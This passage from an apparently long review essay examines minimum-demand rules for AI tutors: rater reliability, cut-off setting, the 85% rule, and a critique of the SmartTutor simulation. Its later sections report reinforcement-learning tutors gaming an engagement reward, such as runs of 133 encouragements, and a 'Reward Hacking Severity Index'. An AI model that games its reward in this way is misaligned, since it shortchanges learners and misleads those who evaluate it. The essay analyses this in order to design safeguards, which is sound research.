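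Automatic ratings of the same tasks can change within weeks. Fox, Robles and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment*, retested two of the tools on the same 12 tasks after seven weeks. Google's Gemini, which had moved to a new version, again scored 58%, but it got three tasks wrong that it had previously got right, and three right that it had got wrong. Coteach, a planning tool for mathematics teachers, fell from 75% to 50%. Adding two rated examples for each level to the prompt raised Gemini's score to 67%, a gain of only one task, and returned Coteach's to 75%.

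These tests used models from late 2025, and stronger ones have come out since, so the accuracy figures may be out of date. An update could still change how the rule treats particular exchanges, and a developer who watches only the average could miss the change. One precaution is to keep a fixed set of exchanges that people have rated, run the rater on them after every update, and check which ratings have changed.

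Programs vary widely in how accurately they label questions by Bloom's taxonomy. Faraji and colleagues tested GPT-5 on 4,179 questions from five collections, using an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrongly assigned labels. GPT-5 scored between 0.71 and 0.76 without examples, and between 0.76 and 0.84 with examples and typical verbs that experienced teachers had chosen from each collection. Older programs trained on one collection scored at least 0.25 lower on average when tested on another, which suggests that the collections apply the same levels differently. A school that uses a program to rate questions should therefore supply examples from its own courses.

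In *RouterArena*, student volunteers and a DeepSeek model gave the same Bloom level to only 54.9% of 450 questions, and came within one level of each other on 76.7%. These figures imply that the ratings were one level apart on 21.8% of the questions and further apart on 23.3%, which contradicts the paper's description of most disagreements as being between neighbouring levels.

Better rating instructions can bring automatic ratings much closer to human ones. *Why Machines Misread Pedagogical Quality* (2026) compared the two on questions that students answer before a lesson. Agreement on a question's depth was 70.5% with the original instructions and 95% with revised ones. Having the model give its reasons before its rating raised agreement to 87% even with the original instructions. Agreement on openness rose from 55.7% to 94.5%, but only with both changes. Developers who revise their instructions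 this way should test them on new examples, because it is easy to fit the wording to disagreements they have already seen.

Labeling dialogue seems to be harder for language models than for trained people. In *The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing* (2025), two people applied ICAP to 244 messages that learners had sent to an AI, with a kappa of 0.91. *Measuring Cognitive Engagement in Collaborative Discourse with an Extended ICAP Framework* (Thomas, 2026) reports agreement of 0.906 to 0.998 among trained people using a seven-point version, but only 0.541 to 0.609 for language models given examples. Refining the definitions raised agreement by 0.10 among people and by less than 0.04 for the models. In *From Dialogue to Task*, the active mode was among the least reliable labels. This is a problem for anyone writing a rule, because the active mode borders on both passive agreement and real reasoning.

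Models can also label the tutor's moves. *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (2026) measured agreement with alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. On 155 messages, alpha was 0.799 among three people and 0.655 to 0.693 between the model and each person. The model did much better at recognising when a learner was asking for help (0.941). Agreement was only 0.72 to 0.74 on explanations, which are among the most important moves to check under a minimum-demand rule. The rater was a different model from the tutor, so the tutor did not rate its own output.

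Models sometimes agree with each other more than people do. Neagu, Messer and colleagues (2026), in *How Do I ...?*, had 11 models and three people sort students' questions to chatbots by type. On the same questions, agreement (kappa) averaged 0.532 among the models and 0.472 among the people. One student asked why they couldn't use a drag force to find a shear stress and then substitute it. Under one scheme, six models labelled this a question about procedure and five a question about causes, while the three people chose three different labels. Agreement among models is weak evidence that they are right, since they may all make the same mistake. But where trained people can't agree on a label, the rule needs clearer wording.

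### Why ranks cannot simply be averaged

All these scales put levels in order without specifying how far apart they are, which is a problem for a rule that numbers the levels and requires a minimum average across tasks or exchanges. Stein and Smith's levels could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and 4, or equally 1, 2, 3 and 6. Both keep the same order, but they can give different averages.

Suppose lesson A has one memorisation task and one "doing mathematics" task, while lesson B has two tasks that use procedures with connections.

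| Numbers for the four levels | Average for lesson A | Average for lesson B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | (1 + 4) / 2 = 2.5 | (3 + 3) / 2 = 3 |
| 1, 2, 3, 6 | (1 + 6) / 2 = 3.5 | (3 + 3) / 2 = 3 |

Lesson B scores higher with the first set of numbers and lesson A scores higher with the second, although the lessons haven't changed. The step up to "doing mathematics" is the same size as the other steps in the first set and three times as large in the second. The Task Analysis Guide doesn't support either assumption.

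Counting the tasks that reach a given level avoids the problem, because the result doesn't depend on how the levels are numbered. A rule could require a certain share of tasks to reach at least the third level. That share would be 50% for lesson A and 100% for lesson B. If only the top level counted, it would be 50% for lesson A and zero for lesson B. The rule-writer still has to choose which level to count, but that is a judgement about teaching that teachers can see and dispute.

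An average demand level makes sense only if the distances between levels are meaningful. Designers could try to establish those distances by using unaided tests to measure how much more pupils learn from one kind of task than from another. Any scale that assigns numbers to a tutor's moves, including the eight-action demand scale in Olukola and Rahimi's simulation, needs the same kind of evidence.

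## Choosing the threshold

A designer who can measure demand reliably still has to decide how much to require at minimum. This raises the assistance dilemma again, here as a choice between telling learners something and asking them to produce it. In *Generalizing the Assistance Formula*, Pavlik and Koedinger trace the argument back to Plato and call it one of the fundamental unsolved problems in the study of learning. LearnLab's page *Assistance dilemma* describes it as a central dispute between supporters of direct instruction and supporters of discovery. The LearnLab researchers don't expect either side to win, because they think the best level of help depends on the goal of the lesson and what the student already knows, and must be determined separately for each kind of help.

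### When an attempt pays

Suppose a pupil reaches a step in an equation, and the tutor can either ask for an attempt or explain the step. Suppose also that a successful attempt is worth 1 unit of learning, a failed attempt 0.1, and an explanation 0.4. These figures are invented, but they make the trade-off easy to see. If the pupil's chance of success is P, an attempt is worth on average

P × 1 + (1 − P) × 0.1 = 0.1 + 0.9P.

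A pupil gains more from trying the step than the 0.4 gained from an explanation only if P, the chance of success, is above one third. A pupil with a 48% chance gains 0.53 from trying, so the tutor should ask. A pupil with a 20% chance gains only 0.28 and would learn more from the explanation. A minimum-demand rule could require the tutor to leave the step to the pupil when P is above this break-even point and allow it to explain when P is below.

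If the developer improves the feedback after a mistake so that a failed attempt is worth 0.3, an attempt is worth 0.3 + 0.7P, and the break-even point falls to one seventh, or about 14%. The pupil with a 20% chance should now try the step, although nothing about the pupil has changed. A developer who borrows a threshold from another tutor is therefore assuming that the two tutors give equally useful feedback.

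Time matters too. Pavlik and Koedinger's "Assistance Formula" divides the expected benefit of an attempt by its expected cost:

L = [P × Sb + (1 − P) × Fb] / [P × Sc + (1 − P) × Fc].

Here L is the learning gained per unit of cost, Sb and Fb are the benefits of success and failure, and Sc and Fc are their costs. Suppose a successful attempt takes one minute, a failed one takes two minutes including feedback, and an explanation takes one minute. With the original gains, an attempt beats an explanation when

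(0.1 + 0.9P) / (2 − P) > 0.4,

which requires P to be above 54%. The pupil with a 48% chance should now get the explanation. If the pupil has plenty of time, the first calculation is the right one. If the lesson ends in ten minutes and there are other steps to learn, the second is.

Both calculations treat every success as equally valuable, which contradicts the Bjorks' theory that an easy retrieval adds little. Suppose instead that a success is worth 2 × (1 − P), which is 1 for a pupil with an even chance and almost nothing for one who was almost certain to succeed. If we again ignore time, an attempt is worth more than 0.4 only when P is between 20% and 75%. Above 75%, an explanation would probably teach the pupil little either, so the tutor should move on to something harder. Pavlik and Koedinger describe the general shape as an inverted U, with the best learning between too much help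 and too little.

Nobody has measured these gains for a conversational tutor. Pavlik and Koedinger had a working model for the time between practice trials and were making progress on how to choose between study and testing, and between worked examples and problems. The formula was a hypothesis for other forms of help.

Data from a million students make a universal threshold look even less likely. Schmucker (2025) used them to evaluate more than 43,000 assistance actions, such as individual hints and keyword definitions, and found that no single type of assistance was best. For each question, the study's algorithm selects which outcome to aim for, weighing success on that question against performance over the whole session. Both outcomes were measured during practice, so the results don't establish which help would have produced the best scores on an unaided test.

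The value of an explanation also changes as a student improves (the expertise reversal effect), so a threshold has to account for the learner's knowledge as well as the quality of the feedback.

### The 85 per cent rule

*The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning* (Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues, 2019) mathematically derives a target success rate that a designer might hope to use instead. The result is correct for the learner the paper describes, but that learner is very unlike a pupil.

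The learner in the model repeatedly chooses between two answers, such as whether a patch of moving dots is drifting left or right. Its impression of each patch is the true signal plus random noise drawn from a bell curve. It makes fewer mistakes when the signal is clearer or when practice has reduced the noise. After each answer, it gets feedback and adjusts itself slightly in the direction that lowers its error rate fastest. Engineers also use this method, called gradient descent, to train neural networks.

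The learner improves fastest when a small gain in skill makes the biggest difference to its error rate. If the task is very easy, it is already right nearly every time. If the task is very hard, it is close to guessing, and slightly better perception rarely changes the answer. Let x be the strength of the signal divided by the size of the noise, and p(x) the height of the bell curve at x. The speed of learning is then proportional to

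x × p(x),

which is greatest when x = 1. At that point the learner makes mistakes 15.87% of the time, so it is right about 84% of the time, which Wilson and colleagues round to 85%. The same formula gives the speed at other success rates.

| Correct answers | Speed of learning compared with the maximum |
|---|---|
| 60% | 40% |
| 69% | 73% |
| 84% | 100% |
| 93% | 80% |
| 98% | 45% |

The exact target matters less than the rule's name suggests, even in the model, where a learner who gets 93% right still improves at four fifths of the maximum rate.

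The best success rate also depends on the noise, and falls to 82% or 75% with two other standard noise distributions, which produce extreme values more often. Some learners have no best rate of this kind. Wilson and colleagues give the example of an ideal learner that remembers everything and weighs all the evidence correctly. It learns the same amount from a given set of examples whether the hard ones come first or last.

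Wilson and colleagues tested the rule only in computer simulations. They trained a simple neural network on artificial data, and a larger one to sort handwritten digits into odd and even, or into small and large. They also used a model of how monkeys learn the moving-dots task. In each simulation, learning peaked at or near 85% accuracy, as expected, since all three learners use some version of gradient descent. The researchers leave tests with people to future work, and say the rule still needs to be extended to questions with more than two possible answers.

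The model leaves out several features of school learning. Its questions have two options, so someone who knows nothing scores 50%. A pupil who knows 70% of the answers and guesses the rest scores 85% on two-option questions but only 70% on questions with no options. The model also has only one kind of difficulty, a weak signal. A pupil who fails to solve 3x + 5 = 20 may instead be missing an idea that an explanation could supply. The simulated learner never forgets, gets bored or leaves the website.

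The model does give a reason to keep adjusting difficulty as the learner improves, whatever the target. If the difficulty stays fixed, the tasks become too easy and progress slows dramatically.

An 85% target would also be a poor rule for minimum demand, even if the number were right for pupils. A tutor could reach the target by setting problems that are much too hard and then supplying most of the steps. A designer can use the success rate to judge demand only if it excludes answers that the pupil produced with help.

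### Trials that varied difficulty

Two research groups have tested different success rates with real learners, and their results seem to point in opposite directions.

*Evaluation of the Impact of Question Difficulty on Engagement and Learning* (Papoušek, Stanislav and Pelánek, 2016) reports an experiment on a public website for practising geography, such as finding countries on a map. The researchers randomly assigned about 37,000 learners to one of four target error rates, 5%, 20%, 35% or 50%, and collected almost 3.3 million answers. The site estimated each person's chance of knowing each place and chose questions to match the target. Every tenth question instead asked about a random place and offered no options, so the researchers could compare learning across groups whose ordinary questions differed in difficulty.

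The people with the easiest questions learned most slowly. The other three groups differed little, and the pattern was similar for answers given after a break of at least ten hours. Easy questions kept more people practising at first, as the table shows, but slightly fewer of them came back.

| Target success rate | Still practising after 10 questions | Returned after more than 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
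| 95% | 89.2% | 15.2% |
| 80% | 87.0% | 16.0% |
| 65% | 84.0% | 16.6% |
| 50% | 81.2% | 16.8% |

By the 100th question, about 26% of each group remained. The return rates have a margin of error of 0.75 percentage points, so only the gap between the easiest questions and the harder ones is at all convincing.

The experiment is better evidence against very easy practice than for any particular target. After about 40 questions, the three harder conditions had almost the same error rate on most maps because people had learned the places or left, which would make differences between these conditions hard to detect. People also left at different points. On the map of European states, those who stayed longest with the easiest questions had known less to begin with, which may explain part of their slower learning.

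*The influence of experiencing success in math on math anxiety* (Jansen, Louwerse and colleagues, 2013) reports a study of 207 children in grades 3 to 6. Three groups practised for six weeks with Math Garden, a program that matches arithmetic problems to each child's ability, at target success rates of 60%, 75% and 90%. A control group did not use the program. All three practice groups improved at mathematics and the control group did not. Children with higher success rates attempted more problems and improved more. Anxiety fell equally in all four groups, so the extra success doesn't seem to have made children less anxious.

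Papoušek and colleagues contrast these findings with their own and suggest that arithmetic procedures may need easier practice than geographical facts. But the conflict is smaller than it looks, because the geography trial didn't test anything close to the 90% that worked best in Math Garden. Its easiest condition aimed for 95%, and the next one for 80%. A best rate in the 80s would be compatible with both results. This doesn't confirm the 85% rule, since neither trial tested 85% and a wide range of other values would fit too.

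How much children learn depends on the number of problems they attempt as well as the difficulty. Suppose each harder problem teaches 20% more, but children attempt 30% fewer of them. They would then learn 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84 times as much as they would have with the easier problems. According to Papoušek and colleagues, easier problems in Math Garden led to more practice, which led to better scores. Easier problems might lose that advantage in a lesson where every child must finish the same 20 problems.

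Short-term engagement would have misled the geography researchers, because the condition with the least learning had the best retention after ten questions. *Impact of Adaptive Educational System Behaviour on Student Motivation* (Papoušek and Pelánek, 2015), an earlier study, judged difficulty by how many questions people answered and how hard they said the questions were. The later paper lists it among studies that relied on a convenient substitute for quality.

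Learners' opinions were somewhat more useful here than in the experiments on interleaving. In the geography trial, learners rated the difficulty as appropriate 66% of the time in the 65% success condition and 55% of the time in the 95% condition, where many found the questions too easy. Even at the most popular difficulty, at least a third of learners wanted something easier or harder.

Both trials changed which question came next, but not how much of a question the tutor would answer for the learner. They can guide how an adaptive system chooses questions, but developers would need a different experiment to learn when a chatbot should refuse to supply a step.

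### A range in place of a point

Teachers often describe the right level of difficulty as the zone of proximal development, the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term for what a learner can do with help but not yet alone. In *Toward Measuring and Maintaining the Zone of Proximal Development*, Murray and Arroyo (2002) tried to define the zone so that tutoring software could measure it. They wanted to keep students from being overwhelmed by hard material or bored by what was easy and repetitive, and argued that their definition gave a fuller account of efficient teaching than the usual tests of mastery.

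The idea requires two measurements, how well the learner does alone and how well with help. Consider three pupils who meet the same step:

| Pupil | Chance of success alone | Chance with a hint | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 98% | Leave the step to the pupil, or set something harder |
| B | 40% | 85% | Ask for an attempt, then give the hint |
| C | 5% | 10% | Explain the step or go back to an earlier idea |

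A rule based only on unaided success would put B and C on the same side of a 50% threshold, although a hint helps one and is almost useless to the other. Their chance of success with a hint distinguishes them, but only if the hint leaves the step unfinished, because any of the three could copy a displayed answer.

Software designers have worked on this for decades. In *Reflections on the Ecolab and the Zone of Proximal Development*, Luckin and du Boulay (2015) discuss how they interpreted Vygotsky's zone in a form a computer could use for Ecolab, a learning program they first reported in 1999. Their interpretation later informed research on how a learner's wider context affects learning. That context makes any numerical estimate of the zone difficult, because pupils also get help from teachers, classmates and parents. A tutor that estimates the zone from its own hints measures only what the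 pupil can do with that tutor.

### Mastery cut-offs as a precedent

Tutoring systems have long used thresholds in mastery learning, where students must show that they know a topic well enough before they move on. *Using a Randomized Experiment to Compare Mastery Learning Thresholds* describes the main approaches. Some systems use a statistical estimate, such as Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, and others require a certain number of correct answers in a row.

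Designers who use a statistical estimate commonly fix the cut-off in advance at 0.95. The pupil in the earlier example starts with a 0.4 chance of knowing a step. If the system ignores any learning during practice, its estimate rises to 0.75 after one correct answer, 0.93 after two and 0.98 after three. A cut-off of 0.95 therefore requires three correct answers, while 0.90 requires two. A mistake after the first correct answer would lower the estimate to 0.27, and the pupil would then need three more correct answers to pass 0.95.

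The choice between 0.90 and 0.95 reflects how a designer weighs two mistakes. The system can move on a pupil who hasn't learned the step, or it can keep drilling one who has. Let A be the cost of moving on too early, B the cost of one unnecessary question, and p the estimated chance that the pupil knows the step. More practice is worthwhile while

(1 − p) × A > p × B,

so practice should stop when p reaches A / (A + B). A cut-off of 0.95 makes sense if moving on too early is 19 times as costly as asking one question too many. With a cut-off of 0.90, the ratio is 9. Neither ratio is obviously right. The higher one is easier to defend for a skill that the rest of the course depends on.

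Researchers have tried to improve on conventional cut-offs by choosing ones that save practice time or classify students more accurately. A more ambitious approach is to test whether students who pass a given cut-off learn the next skill more easily. These goals can require different cut-offs, since one that saves time on one topic may leave students less prepared for another.

An experiment by Cen, Koedinger and Junker in 2007 showed how much practice beyond mastery could cost. LearnLab's *Using learning curves to optimize problem assignment* describes how they first examined records from the Geometry Cognitive Tutor, a program that teaches skills such as finding the area of a shape. They modelled each student's chance of getting a step right as

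log odds of success = student's ability + ease of the skill + (gain per practice × number of practices).

Students were practising some skills far too much and others too little. Their error rate on the area of a rectangle was about 12% at first and still 8% after 18 attempts. On the area of a trapezium, it started at 76% and was still 40% after six attempts, the most any student got.

The researchers then changed the tutor's parameter settings to reduce the unnecessary practice and compared the new version with the old one among high-school students. Students using the new version spent about 22 minutes (12%) less on the six units. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly on a test shortly afterwards or on another two weeks later.

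Much of the 22-minute saving is uncertain. About 14 minutes of it came from the first unit, where the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.19). The clearest saving was five minutes, or 30%, in the second unit. The lack of a significant difference in learning also doesn't rule out a small loss. Still, the result agrees with Rohrer and Taylor's finding that six extra problems in one sitting produced no measurable learning gain. Cen and colleagues accepted that more practice helps people remember for longer if the system spreads it out.

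The parameter settings are the most useful part of this case for a minimum-demand rule. One of them was the system's starting estimate of the probability that a student already knows a skill. If that estimate is 0.7 instead of 0.4 in the earlier calculation, a pupil passes 0.95 after two correct answers instead of three, which is a third less practice under the same cut-off. A developer can therefore publish a threshold, keep it unchanged for years and still alter how much practice it requires by adjusting the estimate behind it. Anyone judging such a rule should ask for both the threshold and the estimate.

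The rectangle example also shows how any minimum can hold students back. A tutor that insists on a full attempt at every step would keep asking students to multiply two sides together long after they could do it reliably. Once a student has mastered a step, the rule needs to let the tutor do it so that the student can work on something harder.

### The dispute over arbitrary cut-offs

School examinations raised the same problem long before AI tutors did. In the 1970s many American schools adopted criterion-referenced tests, which compare students with a fixed standard instead of with one another. Somebody had to decide what score met the standard. In a 1978 paper called *Standards and Criteria*, the education researcher Gene Glass reviewed the methods for setting these cut-offs and concluded that each method was either openly arbitrary or relied on arbitrary assumptions. Knowledge of algebra,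 for example, increases gradually, and nothing special happens between scores of 59 and 60. Glass preferred to ask whether performance was getting better or worse, which requires no cut-off.

James Popham, a leading advocate of criterion-referenced tests, replied that "arbitrary" has two meanings. It can describe a capricious choice, such as picking a number from a hat, or a choice that rests on judgement. If people who know the subject set a cut-off carefully and can explain their reasons, it is arbitrary only in the second sense.

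Popham answers the charge of caprice, but not Glass's deeper objection that careful judges using another method could have arrived at another number. In practice, not everyone needs a cut-off. A ministry that wants to know whether schools are improving can follow average scores, as Glass recommended. But an AI tutor must either give or withhold a step each time a pupil asks for one, so it has to draw a line somewhere, even if the developer never writes it down.

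A demand threshold also has a possible justification that many pass marks lack, because in the break-even model it marks the point where the more useful response switches from explaining to asking. Designers could calculate the threshold if they could measure the gains from each response. Small mistakes in placing it also lose little learning in the model. With the original figures, wrongly asking a pupil with a 30% chance of success to attempt the step loses only 0.03 units of learning, since the attempt yields 0.37 and the explanation 0.40. The same mistake loses 0.21 units with a pupil whose chance is 10%. Designers should therefore worry less about whether the threshold belongs at 30% or 35% than about pupils whose chances the system badly misjudges.

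### How expert panels set a cut score

Examination boards usually give the judgement to a panel. In the Angoff method, named after the American test specialist William Angoff, teachers or other experts imagine a student who only just deserves to pass. For each question, they estimate the chance that this borderline student would answer correctly. Adding up one expert's estimates gives that expert's cut score, and the panel averages them. If three experts reach totals of 5.4, 6.2 and 7.0 on a ten-question test, the average is

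(5.4 + 6.2 + 7.0) / 3 = 6.2.

Panels often then discuss their disagreements, look at how real students performed, and estimate again. The board or government that commissioned the panel makes the final decision and may adjust the number.

In the bookmark method, the experts instead get the questions in order of difficulty. They mark the point where a borderline student would no longer have a good chance of success, often defined as two in three. In another approach, teachers sort students they know into competent and not competent, and the cut score is the one that best separates the two groups. These methods can produce different cut scores for the same test, which is the kind of result Glass had in mind.

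A panel of teachers could set the minimum demand using a version of the bookmark method. The developer would collect real exchanges about the same kind of problem and order them from those where the tutor did nearly everything to those where the pupil did. Each teacher would mark the point in this order where the tutor began to take over work the pupil should have done. The panel would need separate bookmarks for pupils meeting the method for the first time and pupils revising it, because help that is acceptable for a beginner could take over work that a pupil who is revising should do.

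The spread of the bookmarks would be as informative as the average. If most teachers place theirs close together, the rule can be fairly precise, but if the bookmarks are far apart, an average would hide a disagreement about what the exercise is for. The panel should also see how pupils later did on unaided tests, where those results exist. Without them, teachers are judging how much thinking an exchange seems to require, not how much pupils learn from it.

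### Four ways to arrive at a number

Using a panel is one of four main ways to set a threshold. Each can support a different claim, and developers make a mistake when they use one method to make a claim that requires another.

| Route | What it can justify | What it can't justify |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary between categories | The rule protects a kind of thinking that teachers can recognise | Learning suffers below the boundary |
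| Percentile of a reference system | The tutor demands at least as much as most exchanges in that system | The reference system demands enough |
| Expert judgement | Informed people considered the cases and gave reasons | Their number is the best one for learning |
| Measured effect on unaided tests | Learners did better with one minimum than with another | The same number will work for other learners, subjects or feedback |

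A category boundary is the easiest threshold to explain. For example, a rule might require work at either of the two high levels of Stein and Smith's four-level scale of cognitive demand. Language models seldom confuse the high levels with the low ones, so software could apply the rule fairly consistently. But Stein and Smith designed the scale to describe mathematical tasks, and students can still learn from work at the low levels.

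To set the minimum as a percentile, the developer rates the demand of a set of existing exchanges, such as those of experienced human tutors. Suppose there are 1,000 exchanges and the developer puts the minimum at the tenth percentile. About 100 of the human tutors' exchanges would fail. The rest would pass, which shows that the minimum is achievable and may reassure parents that the software won't do more of the pupils' work than people do. However, the minimum depends on which exchanges the developer uses. In the American classrooms that Stein and colleagues studied, most of the demanding tasks lost their demand during the lesson, so a percentile based on those lessons would build the same decline into the tutor. The developer also needs a reason to choose the tenth percentile over the fifth or the twentieth.

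Expert judgement can account for things the other approaches miss, such as whether the class has already seen the method. It is also the only practical option for a new subject with no data. But experts may share a mistaken belief about teaching, and their agreement then makes the threshold look more reliable than it is.

Researchers can connect the threshold to what the rule is supposed to protect only by measuring its effect. They would randomly assign learners to tutors that differ only in their minimum, then compare their scores on an unaided test. The study would need many learners, because neighbouring thresholds will probably have similar effects. Detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between two groups takes roughly 1,600 learners in each, and more if whole classes are assigned together. A major update to the tutor could also make last year's best minimum too high or too low. In the break-even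 example, better feedback moved the threshold from one third to one seventh.

If a higher minimum raises the average score but causes more of the weakest pupils to give up, a perfect trial could measure both effects. Someone would still have to decide, based on their values, whether the higher average justifies more of those pupils giving up.

Most developers will have to choose a number before they have a trial. They can combine two methods that don't need one, using a category to state what the rule protects and a panel to decide where the threshold falls in ordinary exchanges. They can then apply slightly higher and lower thresholds to past conversations and count how many verdicts change. The exact number hardly matters if only one verdict in a hundred changes. If a quarter of them change, many exchanges lie close to the threshold, and teachers should read a sample of those before the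 rule applies to any pupil. Developers could run the same check on Olukola and Rahimi's minimum of 0.4 on a numerical demand scale.

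## A worked case of a numerical minimum

In a simulation published in April 2026, Olukola and Rahimi turned an idea about teaching into a numerical constraint on a program. Their tutor, SmartTutor, teaches introductory Python to simulated learners. They report enough detail for a reader to redo most of the calculations, which is worth doing because several of their conclusions depend on choices that are easy to miss.

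### The simulated tutor and its learners

SmartTutor covers 27 concepts, from variables to inheritance, a way of building one class of object from another. The program scores how well the learner knows each concept from 0 to 1. A concept becomes available once the learner scores 0.5 on all its prerequisites, and it counts as mastered at 0.7.

At each turn the tutor makes one of eight moves, each with a fixed demand score. The researchers chose the scores by comparing ICAP, Bloom's revised taxonomy and Webb's scale.

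| Move | Demand score | Researchers' reason |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage | 0.0 | No thinking required |
| Explain simply | 0.2 | Passive reception |
| Give a hint | 0.3 | Guided recall |
| Explain in detail | 0.4 | Active reception |
| Give an example | 0.5 | Constructive engagement |
| Assess knowledge | 0.5 | Constructive engagement |
| Set an exercise | 0.8 | Independent work |
| Challenge | 1.0 | Applying knowledge in a new way |

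There are three types of learner. An average learner starts with a knowledge level of 0.15. A struggling learner starts at 0.05 and gains 0.8 times as much from each move as an average learner, while an advanced learner starts at 0.30 and gains 1.2 times as much as an average learner. Struggling learners also become confused more easily, and confusion reduces what they learn.

Encouragement raises a simulated learner's engagement more than any other move but teaches the learner nothing. Olukola and Rahimi describe this as a worst case, because a kind word at the right moment can keep a real learner going. They object only to a tutor that encourages far too often.

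### Four constraints and four tutors

The researchers define a safe tutor as one that meets four constraints:

- The tutor never teaches a concept before the learner has its prerequisites.
- Over any ten moves, the learner's average mastery of the available, unmastered concepts rises by at least 0.0023.
- Over any ten moves, average demand is at least 0.4.
- After the first ten moves, the running total of engagement reward is never more than 1.2 times the running total of mastery reward, with both put on the same scale.

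The minimum-demand rule is the third constraint. If d₁ to d₁₀ are the scores of ten consecutive moves, the rule requires

(d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₀) / 10 ≥ 0.4.

Suppose the tutor encourages twice, explains simply twice, gives two hints, and then gives one detailed explanation, one example, one assessment and one exercise. The scores add up to 3.2, so the average is 0.32, which is below the minimum of 0.4. Replacing one encouragement with an exercise brings the total to 4.0 and the average to 0.4, which just passes. Strictly, the paper's formula applies to the expected average, so a tutor can satisfy it and still average below 0.4 in some groups of ten actions.

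The study compares four tutors. The engagement-trained tutor earns reward only for engagement, and the mastery-trained tutor only for mastery. The mixed-reward tutor earns reward for both and for the suitability of the move, with weights of 50% for mastery, 30% for engagement and 20% for suitability. The constrained tutor has the same mixed reward, but the program also enforces the prerequisite rule and the minimum demand. No tutor has to obey the other two constraints, which the researchers check afterwards using the logs.

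Each tutor taught 30 simulated learners, ten of each type, for 150 moves per learner. That makes 4,500 moves per tutor and 18,000 in all. The researchers then ran the constrained tutor for another 30 sessions without the prerequisite rule, and 30 more without the minimum.

### What the minimum changed

| Tutor | Average demand | Groups of ten moves below 0.4 | Mastery gain (struggling, average, advanced) |
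|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement-trained | 0.281 | 70.8% | 0.011, 0.013, 0.013 |
| Mixed-reward | 0.308 | 58.0% | 0.010, 0.012, 0.016 |
| Mastery-trained | 0.393 | 39.1% | 0.014, 0.018, 0.021 |
| Constrained | 0.433 | 5.8% | 0.013, 0.017, 0.022 |

The constrained tutor rarely broke the rule. The mastery-trained tutor broke it in 39.1% of cases, and two thirds of its moves were explanations, but it taught about as well. Struggling and average learners gained slightly more with it, and advanced learners slightly less. An appendix reports mastery differences of 0.08 to 0.14 in the constrained tutor's favour. None of these differences is statistically significant once the researchers correct for the number of comparisons, and they can't be on the same scale as the learning gains, which are about 0.02.

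In this simulation, falling below 0.4 is not evidence that learners lost anything. The design could hardly have shown such a loss, because the researchers assigned each move its own mastery gain and the demand score does not separately affect how much a learner gains. The simulation also has no delayed test, on which learners who had done more of the thinking might have scored higher.

The mastery-trained tutor had an advantage that a real tutor would lack, because its reward came from the same mastery figures that the researchers later used to measure learning. On a real platform, mastery is an estimate, and copied answers can inflate it. Olukola and Rahimi accept that their guarantees cover estimated mastery and may not cover what a learner knows.

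With struggling learners, the constrained tutor also made fewer moves that the simulation classed as inappropriate, about 27 fewer per session than the mastery-trained tutor. The suitability term in the constrained tutor's reward may explain part of the difference. The minimum also seems to have helped, since removing it added about 18 such moves per session with struggling learners and 16 with average ones.

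None of the tutors taught very much. With the constrained tutor, a struggling learner gained an average of 0.013 on each of 27 concepts, or about 0.35 in total. Only the first concept, variables and assignment, has no prerequisites. Even if the whole gain went to that concept, the learner would have risen from 0.05 to 0.40, short of the 0.5 needed to open the next one. The researchers say they observed only the early stage of learning, and on these figures the tutor spent all 150 moves with a struggling learner on variables.

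### Why half the weight was not enough

The mixed-reward tutor encouraged learners even more often than the engagement-trained one, although mastery had the largest weight in its reward. Olukola and Rahimi suggest that encouragement offered a small but reliable reward when the gain from teaching was uncertain. They put that reward at 0.24, the weight on engagement (0.3) multiplied by the boost from encouragement (0.8).

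That calculation leaves out the units. Before applying the weights, the program multiplies changes in engagement by 3 and changes in mastery by 100. An encouragement is therefore worth up to

0.3 × 3 × 0.8 = 0.72.

The paper describes mastery gains as around 0.01 per move, which would add 0.5 × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5 to the reward. The mastery-trained tutor's average gain was nearer 0.003, which adds about 0.16. A teaching move can also receive some engagement reward, but encouragement starts with a much larger reward.

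The stated weights of 50% and 30% therefore give a misleading idea of the tutor's priorities. A designer might get quite different behaviour by changing only the multipliers. The researchers tried only one set of weights and say they don't yet know whether the pattern holds with others. Their result supports a minimum as protection against a badly balanced reward, but it doesn't show that every mixed reward will fail.

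### Removing one constraint at a time

Olukola and Rahimi conclude that the minimum demand contributed most to safety. Without it, some runs mostly repeated a single move. In one, 137 of the 150 moves were simple explanations, and in another 133 were encouragements. A third run gave an example 140 times, though examples score 0.5 and would have comfortably met the minimum.

The mixed-reward tutor has the same reward weights as the constrained tutor but neither of its two enforced constraints, so it completes the set of four possible combinations of those constraints. The paper doesn't present the four together. The table shows how often each combination fell below the minimum.

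| | Prerequisite rule off | Prerequisite rule on |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum demand off | 58.0% | 68.3% |
| Minimum demand on | 60.4% | 5.8% |

Enforcing the minimum alone didn't help. The tutor fell below 0.4 in 60.4% of cases, compared with 58.0% when nothing was enforced. The prerequisite rule alone didn't help either. Violations became rare only when both rules were enforced.

The researchers attribute the 60.4% to a loss of variety. They suggest that the prerequisite rule narrows the choice of concepts and so leads the tutor to vary its moves more. That might explain why an unrestricted tutor would choose worse moves, but not why an active minimum failed to block them. A filter that removed any low-demand move that would pull the average below 0.4 should work however little the tutor favors variety. Either SmartTutor's filter is weaker than that, or something in the program stops it from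 working when the prerequisite rule is off.

This makes it hard to call the minimum the main safeguard. The severity index described below, which combines several kinds of violation, also did not differ significantly between the two removals (p = 0.285). A developer copying the design should first check that the enforcement works alone, ideally by testing it on a tutor that always tries to encourage.

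### The severity index

To compare tutors with a single number, the researchers introduce the Reward Hacking Severity Index. It is meant to be high when a tutor earns a lot of reward while breaking the constraints:

index = (tutor's total reward / highest total reward) × √[(P² + D² + E²) / 3].

P, D and E are the tutor's violation rates for progress, minimum demand and the balance between engagement and mastery. The prerequisite rule is left out because the program enforces it directly. The constrained tutor earned 64.42, against 148.84 for the engagement-trained tutor, and its violation rates were 21.4%, 5.8% and 34.5%. Its index is

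(64.42 / 148.84) × √[(0.214² + 0.058² + 0.345²) / 3] = 0.4328 × 0.2368 ≈ 0.102.

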